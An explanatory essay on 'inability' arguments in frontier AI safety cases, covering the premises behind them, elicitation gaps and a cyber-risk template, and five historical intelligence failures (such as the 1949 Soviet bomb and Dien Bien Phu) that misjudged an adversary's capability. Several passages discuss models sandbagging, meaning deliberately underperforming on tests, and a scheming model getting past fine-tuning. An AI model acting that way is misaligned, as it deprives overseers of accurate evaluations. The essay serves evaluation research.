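# How reliable are "the actor cannot do it" arguments in AI safety cases

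## What an inability argument claims and what it rests on

An inability argument is the claim that an AI system is acceptably safe because the actor could not cause serious harm with it, even without safeguards. The actor may be the AI system acting alone, or a person or group using it. Companies that build frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, relied heavily on this argument in their early safety assessments, often without stating it explicitly. It can be one of several arguments in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

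*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance used to mean following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push developers to examine the safety of a system as a whole. A safety case treats the system as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. It needs an objective (such as a ceiling on the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people), arguments that the system meets the objective, evidence for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which the case holds). Some safety engineers think the practice creates false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way.

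*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible safety arguments for AI into four types and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument claims that the AI system cannot do the harm, just as an infant who cannot walk yet cannot steal the diamond. A control argument claims that the system could do harm but that restrictions and monitoring prevent it, as jail stops a capable robber. A trustworthiness argument claims that the system reliably behaves well although it could do otherwise, like a robber who could steal the diamond but does not. A deference argument relies on an AI adviser credible enough to vouch for other systems, much as one might take the word of the head of the security firm.

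Of these, inability makes the strongest claim about what is possible. It has to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the system runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, or where the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and anyone can remove its restrictions. Showing that a model refuses harmful requests is therefore not enough, because refusal is a safeguard and an inability argument has to hold without it. Current writing sometimes blurs the difference between refusal and inability. For example, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) puts the claim that a system could not do serious harm, however people alter or use it, under the same heading as training that makes a model refuse forbidden requests.

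### The six premises

Clymer and colleagues state the standard argument as six premises. The testers it refers to are a red team, people whose job is to think and act like an attacker.

1. The testers have identified strategies that users or AI systems could pursue to cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted the system.
2. They have designed proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
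3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those very tasks, for example on records of people performing them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at the tasks.
5. The system will go on failing for as long as the deployment lasts, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The testers are close enough to real users, and to the AI systems themselves, in their skill at finding harmful strategies.

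Only the third is something a test result reports. The other five are judgements about the test, the testers and the future.

A proxy task is a safe, gradable stand-in for a dangerous one. Premise 2 requires only that failure on the proxy imply failure on the real task. This favours easy proxies, because failure on a proxy harder than the real task would show very little. One of Clymer and colleagues' threat models is an AI system that keeps itself running on the internet by earning money, and their example proxy is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. A system that cannot open the account is unlikely to earn the money it needs. The inference also fails if the system can do the real task without doing the proxy, for example by earning money in a way that needs no such account.

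Premises 3 and 4 concern elicitation, the effort that testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, training, computing budget or tools. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do when more effort goes in. Testers can prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, they must rule out that the ability is hidden. Clymer and colleagues treated supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked demonstrations, as the best available check. They also listed ways it could fail: the model might be able to do the task by a method that the demonstrations do not contain, the optimisation might go wrong, the data might be too scarce or too uniform, or a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training on purpose. They wrote that nobody understood well when the method's assumptions hold.

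Premise 5 is that the inability will last. A model that keeps learning from its users may gain abilities it lacked, and anyone who has the weights can train it further. A developer can monitor for such changes, but this helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model.

Clymer and colleagues singled out the sixth premise as potentially hard to justify, mainly because of scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, act in steps, keep notes and check its work. A handful of testers will probably not find the best scaffolding for a task before the rest of the world does. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose a safety margin between the capability that testers measured and the capability threshold, above which the inability argument no longer applies. Testers can estimate the margin with a graded series of tasks, from easier versions of the dangerous task up to a real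 attack. If the system gets no further than the second task, the tasks it still fails are the margin.

### A worked template, from objective to score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out the full argument for one kind of harm, cyberattacks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. They used a notation with three elements. Claims are statements about the world, which become more specific from the top of the diagram to the bottom. Arguments replace a claim with more specific ones, either by splitting it into parts or by substituting something testable. Evidence supports the lowest claims. Each argument step also carries a side-claim that the step is legitimate. Where they saw a way that a claim could be false despite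 its evidence, they attached a statement of that reason, called a defeater.

The safety case's top-level objective is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues kept this objective qualitative because they thought nobody could yet evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI reliably. They then split cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Testers can list conventional attacks and test for them, but they cannot write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The claim about novel attacks therefore rests on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. This part of the case is a commitment to notice and respond to novel attacks in time rather than an inability argument.

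On the conventional side, the next level down consists of risk models, each made up of a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. The non-expert, such as a data analyst, has technical skills but little or no knowledge of security. The apprentice has one to three years of professional security experience.

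Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they already had, but the template counts it only when it raises an attacker by a whole tier. A tool that let a non-expert try ten times as many simple attacks, but no better ones, would count as no uplift. Goemans and colleagues say later work should cover larger-scale and more frequent attacks. They also have developers start with the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a system that doesn't help with these is unlikely to help with anything harder. This works if the tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the AI system.

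The proxy tasks for this risk model are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them. In each exercise, the contestant has to retrieve a hidden string of characters from a target system, so grading is automatic. The pass mark is based on how a non-expert and an apprentice score with only internet search, which evaluators ideally learn from experiments and otherwise from expert estimates. The authors acknowledge that volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as a real attacker.

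Testers then choose an evaluation setup. They can run the model automatically, run it automatically with a person who may add prompts or adjust the scaffolding, or give it to human participants and measure how much it helps them. Automated runs matter even when the worry is a human attacker, because someone with technical skill could build an agent on top of the model, and that agent might do better than the same person chatting with the model.

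The argument's lowest-level claim is that, in automated tests with human oversight, the system did not score above the apprentice baseline on the tasks. The evidence for this claim is the score and a second review of it. All the higher-level claims, up to the claim that there is no unacceptable cyber risk, depend on this limited result.

Before a low test score can support an inability argument, testers must show that it doesn't understate what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In "prosaic" under-elicitation, testers put in less effort than the attacker foreseeably would. In sandbagging, the model deliberately underperforms on the test. The effort required of testers depends on the attacker. For the strongest attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, fine-tuning, scaffolding and tools until the model's performance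 stops rising.

The template marks three side-claims as assumptions without evidence. The first is that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, which is harmless because the two are opposites. The second is that the choice of tasks and the pass marks are the only aspects of the proxy tasks that matter. The third is that prosaic under-elicitation and sandbagging together cover every key source of under-elicitation. The second and third both say that a list is complete, which no score can establish. The third also looks doubtful, because fine-tuning can fail to converge even when the testers are diligent and the model is not deceiving anyone. Goemans and colleagues mention this possibility under sandbagging, but it fits neither category comfortably.

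### The defeaters, and how doubt adds up

The template has eight numbered defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate how likely each one is to hold, using a panel of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. The instances played economists, policy analysts and other experts, and revised their answers over up to five rounds.

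| Defeater | Step it attacks | Panel's estimate that it holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm from novel attacks may arrive faster than monitoring can catch it | Objective | 71% |
| Developers have strong incentives not to shut a system down | Objective | 67% |
| Some attack methods are secret, so risk models miss them | Risk models | 69% |
| Evaluators under pressure may pick tasks the system does badly | Proxy tasks | 66% |
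| Combined scores may miss real-world capability | Proxy tasks | 68% |
| Evaluators cannot see every enhancement that others make | Evaluation | 62% |
| Some attackers hold better training data than the evaluators | Evaluation | 73% |
| A scheming model may get past fine-tuning | Evaluation | 19% |

These numbers are poor measurements. The panel did well on a hundred ordinary forecasting questions, but that is a different task, and the small spread between runs shows only that one model gives similar answers each time. Barrett and colleagues also expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the defeaters. The list does show that most of the doubts are about what evaluators know and have an incentive to do, and few are about the model.

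The arithmetic in the same paper is more useful. The parts of an inability argument form a conjunction, so the argument goes through only if all of them are true. For independent parts, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidences:

P(whole) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the parts are not independent, adding up the doubts still gives a floor:

P(whole) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

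If an assessor is 90% sure of each of Clymer's six premises, and the premises are independent, confidence in the argument is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Without assuming independence, it could be anywhere between 40% and 90%. Barrett and colleagues worked through a small, seven-component piece of the Goemans template and found that 95% confidence in the whole piece required about 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in a component that is a forecast, such as whether executives would take a profitable system offline. These figures are probabilities that the argument is sound. A system can be harmless even if the argument that it is harmless fails, so 53% does not mean a 47% chance of catastrophe.

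### Two kinds of actor

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model is able to do X" from "a user is able to do X using the model". The second can be true when the first is false. For example, a model that cannot write working malware may still enable an inexperienced programmer to write it.

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for human actors and left AI systems acting on their own to later research. Google DeepMind built a case for an AI system acting on its own, arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reconstructs the argument from two premises: such harm would require both the stealth of a top human and situational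 awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of what it is and its circumstances), and the model lacked at least one of them.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an indirect inability argument. A direct argument rests on tests of the harmful act or something close to it, while an indirect one shows that the actor lacks a skill the act supposedly requires. The indirect argument therefore also needs the premise that the skill is necessary. The reviewers of the Gemini case challenged that premise with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The outage required no stealth, only access to a privileged channel and a lapse in ordinary checks. It shows that severe harm can occur without stealth, which the argument treated as necessary, though it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

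The choice of actor also changes what testers have to measure. For a person using AI, testers compare how far the person gets with and without the model. An AI system acting alone is measured against an absolute threshold. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a greater concern in this case because the system being tested is also the actor that might cause harm.

### "Cannot", and the conditions attached to it

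Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". On this account, a model can fail a test and still have the capability. They give the example of an expert who can tell real Ming vases from forgeries but gets them wrong in a badly lit room. A language model's performance similarly depends on the prompt, the method of sampling its answers and the software around it. Any conclusion from a test that a model "cannot" do a task therefore depends on the conditions the test used.

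Sometimes an inability finding holds only for an actor with a certain amount of money and time. Goemans and colleagues assume a technical non-expert has up to $1,000 and several weeks. Their best-resourced states spend up to $1 billion and years on an operation, and can fine-tune a model on private data. A finding that the non-expert cannot succeed does not apply to these states.

"Cannot with these tools" describes a different limit, set by the model's tool access, meaning the programs, networks, accounts and machines it can use. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed the Gemini case, they could not establish whether the "AI model" in its main claim was the language model alone or included scaffolding, long-term memory and tools. Harding and Sharadin treat scaffolding as a background condition of the test, but add that a sufficiently complex arrangement is better regarded as a new model. If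 so, a finding about the bare model does not show what the product that customers use can do.

An inability argument may claim only that the actor cannot do something yet. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that expires. It includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in scaffolding and prompting and for a stated amount of further training, and once progress has used up the buffer, the developer must write a new case. An expiry date is less useful for a model with published weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

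An unqualified "cannot" would have to hold for any budget, any obtainable tool and any foreseeable improvement. Testers almost never establish that much. They usually establish one of the narrower findings, and the risk is that claims higher up the diagram leave out its qualification.

### Why developers began with this argument

Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the "simplest and best understood argument" for expecting a system not to do something. Developers also already had material for it. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument, even if they don't write it down. In 2024, the other types of argument had no established methods. Models were also weak. Clymer and colleagues wrote that year that AI systems seemed "utterly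 incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes in any environment they might plausibly end up in.

The argument's deeper appeal is that it holds even if the model has the worst motives. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* defines inability as holding even if the model were sufficiently motivated and nothing else stood in its way. The argument therefore doesn't require proof that the model is aligned, meaning that its goals match what its developers intend, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that. But motives still matter when testing ability, because a test measures ability only if the model performs at its best, and a model with bad motives and enough awareness has a reason to underperform. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues judged frontier models very unlikely to be capable of underperforming deliberately, and thought the problem mattered less when the concern is people misusing the model.

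Everyone who set out the argument also expected it to stop working as AI systems became more capable. Clymer and colleagues rated it strong on practicality and on the confidence it can provide, but weak on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. The AI Security Institute adds that confidence should start to fall before a system crosses a threshold, because small test errors begin to matter once scores are close to it. Developers are also trying to build some of the abilities that a system must lack for the argument to hold, such as situational awareness, which makes a product more useful.

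The premises of an inability argument are still used after the argument itself no longer applies. A control argument claims that neither users nor the AI system can get past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues support that claim in the same way, by identifying the strategies, testing them, and inferring from their failure that the actor cannot do it.

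## Past assessments that wrongly judged an adversary incapable

Intelligence services and general staffs relied on inability arguments long before anyone wrote one for an AI system. They could not test an adversary, so they reasoned from what it owned, what it had done before, and what they would have needed to do the same thing. Apart from the lack of testing, their arguments rested on much the same premises as an AI developer's, and events have since shown whether their conclusions were true. The five cases below show which premise failed and why. All five are failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often such judgments are wrong.

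Estimates of an adversary usually cover both what it can do and what it intends to do. In several of these cases, officials also misread intentions, fell for deception or ignored warnings. A case is evidence against inability arguments only to the extent that misjudging capability contributed to the harm.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

In July 1949 a committee of American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and could not have one before mid-1950. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb on 29 August 1949. The Americans found out because an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September caught radioactive debris in its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the other 111, according to Burr's (2009) collection of declassified documents on the test.

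In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) traces the 1953 date to a single paragraph from October 1946, in which the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Its analysts warned that such projections were "at best educated guesswork". They regularly revisited the question over the next three years and moved towards the later end of the range, so that, in Steury's judgment, their projections became more precise but less accurate. They repeated the 1953 date on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Burr found it again in a paper of 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it.

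Soviet secrecy had left the analysts with almost no direct evidence, so they estimated what the Soviet programme could do from its industrial capacity and, above all, its uranium supply. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore containing 50% uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained 1–2%. Western governments had also restricted exports of equipment that might help produce uranium. The analysts concluded that ore would limit the size of the Soviet programme, and they based their estimates of how long the rest would take on the American wartime project. This was an indirect inability argument, with uranium as the missing requirement.

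Western analysts had early evidence that the Soviet Union could process uranium on a large scale. In December 1946, an engineer at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant had started making a highly purified metal used in uranium production. By January 1947 the works was shipping 30 tons of it a month, while the United States produced 3–5 tons a year. Shipping papers later linked the deliveries to a uranium plant near Moscow, and wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's figures. This evidence suggested that the Soviet Union was processing far more uranium than its known reserves allowed. The analysts noticed the conflict but trusted the reserve estimates, writing in June 1947 that a project of this size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves". Those estimates came from pre-war geological surveys, and by 1946 the Soviets were already mining deposits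 in the Urals for which Western analysts had no direct evidence.

So the weakest premise in the argument became the reason for rejecting the evidence against it.

The July 1949 estimate included a safety margin. In a covering note, the State Department explained that military planners used these figures and "place a premium on being safe", so the committee had assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. This margin covered the pace of future Soviet work, but much of the work was already done. The committee had firm evidence of only one of the two production routes it considered, and that route alone could not have yielded a bomb before mid-1951. It had not heard even low-grade rumours of supplies for the other route, which was the one the Soviets used. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written after the test, concluded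 that at least one Soviet production reactor must have been running since about October 1948.

Espionage, the obvious rival explanation, accounts for perhaps half of the error. Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two, and subtracting two years from mid-1953 still gives mid-1951. The analysts could also have allowed for espionage, but as late as 1950 they believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the American project. Inattention played a part as well. None of the roughly 80 estimates that the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt specifically with the Soviet bomb. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* stresses how old and sparse the intelligence was, which is a fair excuse for not knowing the date but a weaker one for calling one date the most probable.

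The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". Even measured from the earliest date in the estimate, the error was around ten months, and measured from the most probable date, it was almost four years. The committee's chairman read out the 1953 figure, and one senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

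### The guns above Dien Bien Phu, 1954

France had been fighting the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement in Vietnam, since 1946. In November 1953 French paratroopers seized the valley of Dien Bien Phu, in the far north-west, and turned it into a fortified camp supplied by air. The French modelled it on Na San, a similar camp whose garrison had beaten off a Viet Minh assault a year earlier. The attackers at Na San ran into mines, barbed wire and machine-gun fire while French aircraft bombed them freely, and their commander, Võ Nguyên Giáp, gave up within days.

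The French commander-in-chief, General Henri Navarre, expected something similar. According to Goscha, in *The Battle of Điện Biên Phủ*, Navarre did not think the Viet Minh could bring in the heavy artillery and anti-aircraft guns needed to destroy a camp's artillery and airstrip. He also doubted that they could supply a long battle in the highlands, and hoped that China would not increase its aid. Shull (1999) recounts in *The Battle of Dien Bien Phu* that his intelligence staff had told him much the same, and he expected to face a single division. Kirscher (2002) found this assumption in the air force's operation order too, in *Le rôle du génie dans les bases aéroterrestres*.

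Na San was in effect a test that the Viet Minh had failed, and they studied why. According to Goscha, they and their Chinese advisers decided that next time they would need massed and accurate artillery, anti-aircraft guns to keep supply planes away, a fleet of trucks, tens of thousands of labourers to repair roads and carry loads, and enough rice and medicine for a long siege. They then assembled all of it. About 600 trucks brought weapons and ammunition from the Chinese border to a road hub some 50 miles from the valley. Technicians there took the guns apart, porters and animals hauled the pieces into the hills, and specialists put them back together in hidden positions. The Vietnamese counted 261,453 porters and 21,000 pack-bikes. French aircraft bombed the roads continually and destroyed 32 of the trucks, while another 43 overturned in accidents.

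According to Goscha, trucks moved most of the heavy weapons most of the way, and the Viet Minh could not have won without them. Accounts of the battle often emphasize the porters instead. One in Small Wars Journal faults the French for failing to imagine that an "unmodernized adversary" could sustain heavy artillery without mechanised transport. Goscha's evidence suggests a different mistake, because the Viet Minh combined trucks with human labour. An assessor who considered either alone would probably have concluded that the guns could not get there.

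Colonel Piroth, the French artillery commander at Dien Bien Phu, promised that his guns would destroy any Viet Minh gun before it could fire three rounds. The Viet Minh bombardment began on 13 March 1954. Within four days the airstrip was largely unusable, and Piroth had killed himself. The camp surrendered on 7 May.

The French estimate was closer to the truth in January than in March. Giáp called off a first attack in January, partly because some of his artillery had not arrived. *Indochine 1954*, a history on the French government's remembrance site Chemins de mémoire, reports that Chinese supplies then increased sharply after the great powers announced a peace conference at Geneva. Navarre knew by early January that guns were reaching the hills, but he went ahead with a separate offensive further south, which tied up troops that might have reinforced the valley. By then the French could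 no longer argue that the enemy was unable to bring guns, only that French guns would silence them. This was in effect a control argument, which needs different evidence, but the French remained as confident as before.

VietNamNet's *Dien Bien Phu battle and French classified documents* reports that a French commission of inquiry under General Georges Catroux, whose findings the government kept secret until 2005, decided that other generals could not have done better against a growing, Chinese-backed army. Navarre had also asked in July 1953 whether he was supposed to defend neighbouring Laos, one of the reasons for occupying the valley. The government didn't tell him that he was not until 4 December, the day after he had ordered his troops to hold Dien Bien Phu at all costs. This helps explain why a garrison was there and why nobody could rescue it. But Shull adds that the French were so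 sure of their superiority that they didn't dig in their own artillery. That mistake follows directly from what they believed the enemy could do, and neither a shortage of troops nor confusion in Paris explains it.

Nor was the problem a lack of information. French intelligence was reading Viet Minh radio messages and knew the hour of the attack.

### Egypt's limited war, 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked the Israeli forces holding the Sinai peninsula and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. Israeli military intelligence had considered war unlikely because of reasoning that Israelis came to call "the concept". According to one summary quoted by the Israeli research institute INSS, the concept was that Egypt could not carry out the necessary bombing deep inside Israel, so it "would not start a war it could not win". American agencies reasoned similarly. *Excessive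 Reliance on Deterrence Theory* (Cohen and Davis, 2012) reports that an Arab attack seemed "highly illogical" to them given Israel's military superiority, and that the US government assumed until the last moment that Israeli deterrence would hold.

The concept was that Egypt wanted to recover Sinai by force, and that to do so it had to defeat Israel. Defeating Israel would require aircraft that could strike Israeli airfields and cities. Egypt lacked these aircraft, so it would wait until it had them.

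The statement about aircraft was true, but it was wrong to assume that President Anwar Sadat needed to defeat Israel. He wanted a war that would change the political situation, even without a military victory. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and dug in on a strip of the far bank, where anti-aircraft missiles could protect them from the Israeli air force. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) describes the aim as creating momentum that would undermine Israel's whole security doctrine, and faults Israel's generals and political leaders, as well as its intelligence officers, for missing it.

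Egypt did not win the war militarily. By the time the fighting stopped, Israeli troops had crossed the canal in the other direction and cut off an Egyptian army. The finding that Egypt could not defeat Israel was therefore correct, but Egypt was not trying to do that. Deep bombing served as what a safety case would call a proxy task, and Egypt's inability to do it was no evidence about whether it could carry out the attack Sadat had in mind. The reviewers of the Gemini safety case raised the same kind of objection about stealth.

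This case is the furthest of the five from a pure inability argument, because the conclusion was about what Egypt would choose to do. Some analysts had considered the possibility of a limited war. Penney notes in *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that American analysts considered that Sadat might start a war he knew he would lose, but still judged that there would be no attack.

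Deception and false alarms also contributed to the misjudgment. Sadat called 1971 the "Year of Decision" but let it pass, then made more threats in 1972. By 1973, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, Israeli intelligence regarded his threats as empty. Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that in the best-known intelligence failures, the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who use intelligence and seldom from the people who collect it. Israel in 1973 fits this only in part, because its political and military leaders did not know that on 5 October five of the six senior Israeli analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely.

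The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* raises a more basic objection to the standard account, which it traces to the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry that Prime Minister Golda Meir set up six weeks before an election. The article argues that any analyst needs working assumptions, and that flexible assumptions that turn out to be wrong are neither dogma nor groupthink. This is right about assumptions in general, since one cannot assess whether an adversary can do something without assuming what that would require. But the assumption that Egypt needed long-range aircraft also gave Israel a reason to discount the preparations it could see along the canal, and an assumption used to discount evidence needs more checking than most.

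### Iraq's abandoned method, 1991

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western governments suspected that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons. They watched mainly for modern methods of uranium enrichment, which depend on specialised parts that Iraq would have to buy abroad. After the war, the United Nations required Iraq to disclose its weapons programmes as a condition of the ceasefire. That summer, inspectors found that Iraq had spent heavily on an older method that the United States had used during the Second World War and abandoned soon afterwards for cheaper ones. In late June, the inspectors caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying the equipment away, and Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

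The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) reports that the American target list contained two nuclear sites when the bombing began in January 1991. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty sites that had played a part in Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and described sixteen of them as main facilities.

Analysts gave little weight to the possibility that Iraq would enrich uranium with an old method the Americans had dropped as inefficient. They reasoned that a country with a free choice would not pick it, and nobody had tested whether Iraq could make it work. But Iraq's options were limited, because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981 and export controls made modern methods hard to acquire. Iraq also had oil money to spend. The old method used more ordinary industrial goods, so Iraq's purchases attracted less notice, and its inefficiency made analysts less likely to look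 for it.

The standard argument's first premise, that the assessors have identified the strategies an actor could pursue, was false in Iraq's case. Iraq had a programme that did not use modern equipment, so the assessors would have learned nothing about it from tracking Iraq's progress with such equipment, however carefully they did so.

Concealment explains part of this. Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors routinely visited the sites it declared, which did not include these. But analysts should have expected secrecy and allowed for it when estimating what Iraq could do. They were right that Iraq had no bomb by 1991, but they misjudged how far it had come and by what route. Their embarrassment helped push later estimates of Iraq's weapons too far in the opposite direction.

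### The plan that Israel had read, 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. The Israeli army counted about 5,500 attackers, who came through 114 breaches in the border fence under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. The attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage.

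Israeli intelligence had Hamas's invasion plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", before the attack of October 2023. The plan provided for a surprise assault on the army division stationed around Gaza and for the taking of hostages. An inquiry by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, found that Israel had learned of a Hamas invasion plan as early as 2018 and that the agency had not considered it a realistic threat (Michigan Public, 2025). Accounts differ on when the army obtained the plan. Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports that it arrived in 2018 and that intelligence officers dismissed it as unrealistic, while JNS reports that military intelligence acquired it in 2022. DW reports that Hamas considered carrying out the plan in May 2021, and that military intelligence was unaware of it then. Even on the latest of these dates, the army had the plan for nine months before the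 attack.

Unlike in the other four cases, officials had read Hamas's own written strategy, and they decided that the group could not carry it out. They did not have to think of the strategies Hamas might use, which is normally the hardest part of an inability argument.

Israeli assessments relied on an older picture of Hamas. After eleven days of fighting in May 2021, the army believed that it had deterred the group and dealt with its tunnels. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports that the army later concluded Hamas had come out of that conflict with more confidence and more operational capability. The new underground barrier along the border, which closed one route into Israel, may have added to the army's sense of security. According to Ynet, Hamas developed the invasion plan in response to that barrier.

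A sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, warned senior officers by e-mail that Hamas forces had practised the plan. IDA, an American defence research institute, reprints a passage in which the sergeant wrote, "It is no longer a plan only on paper." Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the head of the army had never heard of Jericho Wall.

An expert panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman later reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. It published its main findings in November 2025. Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* quotes the panel's official summary, which says the surprise "did not emerge from a vacuum or a lack of information". Israel National News lists the panel's six causes, which include a mistaken perception of Hamas, a failure to engage with the Jericho Wall plan, poor decisions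 on the night itself, and a persistent gap between how the army defined the threat and how it prepared for it. A better estimate of Hamas would therefore not have been enough by itself.

The army says it both misjudged Hamas's intentions and underestimated its capabilities (PBS, *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7*, 2025). The belief that Hamas was deterred and the belief that it could not invade supported each other. Thinking Hamas was deterred made it easier to dismiss its exercises as show rather than evidence of what it could do, and thinking it could not invade left less reason to check whether it was really deterred. Hamas encouraged the belief that it was deterred by publicly seeking a ceasefire while it prepared.

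Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic defence of people in this position. Wohlstetter argued that the signs of a coming attack look clear only afterwards, because beforehand they are mixed with many irrelevant and misleading ones. This fits the night of 6 October, when Hamas operatives switched on Israeli SIM cards and there was other unusual activity, but none of it pointed unmistakably to an invasion. The argument fits the preceding months less well, because a written plan and exercises that followed it were clearer signs of an attack.

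### Errors that recur

The Soviet and Iraqi cases are the best evidence about inability arguments because the adversary's intentions were hardly in dispute. American analysts assumed that Stalin was trying to build a bomb, and many suspected that Saddam Hussein was too. Dien Bien Phu is nearly as good, since Navarre wanted the enemy to attack and was wrong about what would happen when it did. The two Israeli cases are weaker evidence, and in 1973 the narrow judgment about capability was in fact true.

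Many of these misjudgments came from what intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks, wants and works as one would in its place. It is hard to avoid when evidence is short, because one's own experience is the most detailed model available. The American analysts of 1946 said openly that they were using their own experience. Something closer to contempt can lead to the same underestimate. Marcel Bigeard, a French officer whom the Viet Minh captured at Dien Bien Phu, admitted afterwards that the French army had thought the Vietnamese fit only to be drivers or nurses.

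One form of mirror-imaging is to judge an actor by one's own standards of efficiency. A method is inefficient only compared with an alternative, and the actor may not have that alternative. The Soviets mined ore that no American would have bothered with, because it was the ore they had. Iraq used a method that the Americans had dropped. In both cases the assessors had good reasons not to do it that way themselves, but those reasons had no bearing on whether it would work.

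Assessors also assume that the actor must take the usual route. Blocking that route shows that the actor is incapable only if there are no others, and assessors tend to list only the routes that have been used before. The Viet Minh moved artillery into the hills in pieces. Egypt had no air force that could beat Israel's, so it protected its troops with ground-based missiles. Hamas went through the fence after Israel had blocked the ground beneath it. None of these methods was especially ingenious, and each defender already knew of most of the elements but had not put them together for this purpose. Doing so takes time and motivation, and the actor had more of both.

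An assessor can be right about an adversary's resources and routes and still be wrong about what the adversary would count as success. Egypt is the clearest example, and Dien Bien Phu is another. Goscha notes that Ho Chi Minh, the Viet Minh leader, and his party admitted among themselves in July 1954 that they could not yet defeat the French army in Indochina as a whole. A French officer who had said so a year earlier would have been right, but this would not have helped France, because the Viet Minh needed just one large victory before the negotiations. The troops France lost at Dien Bien Phu were less than 3.3% of the forces on its side. The Soviet case is partly similar. Burr notes that the Soviets did not produce bombs in quantity until 1953, so the date the Americans predicted was not far off for a usable arsenal, but one explosion was enough to end the American monopoly.

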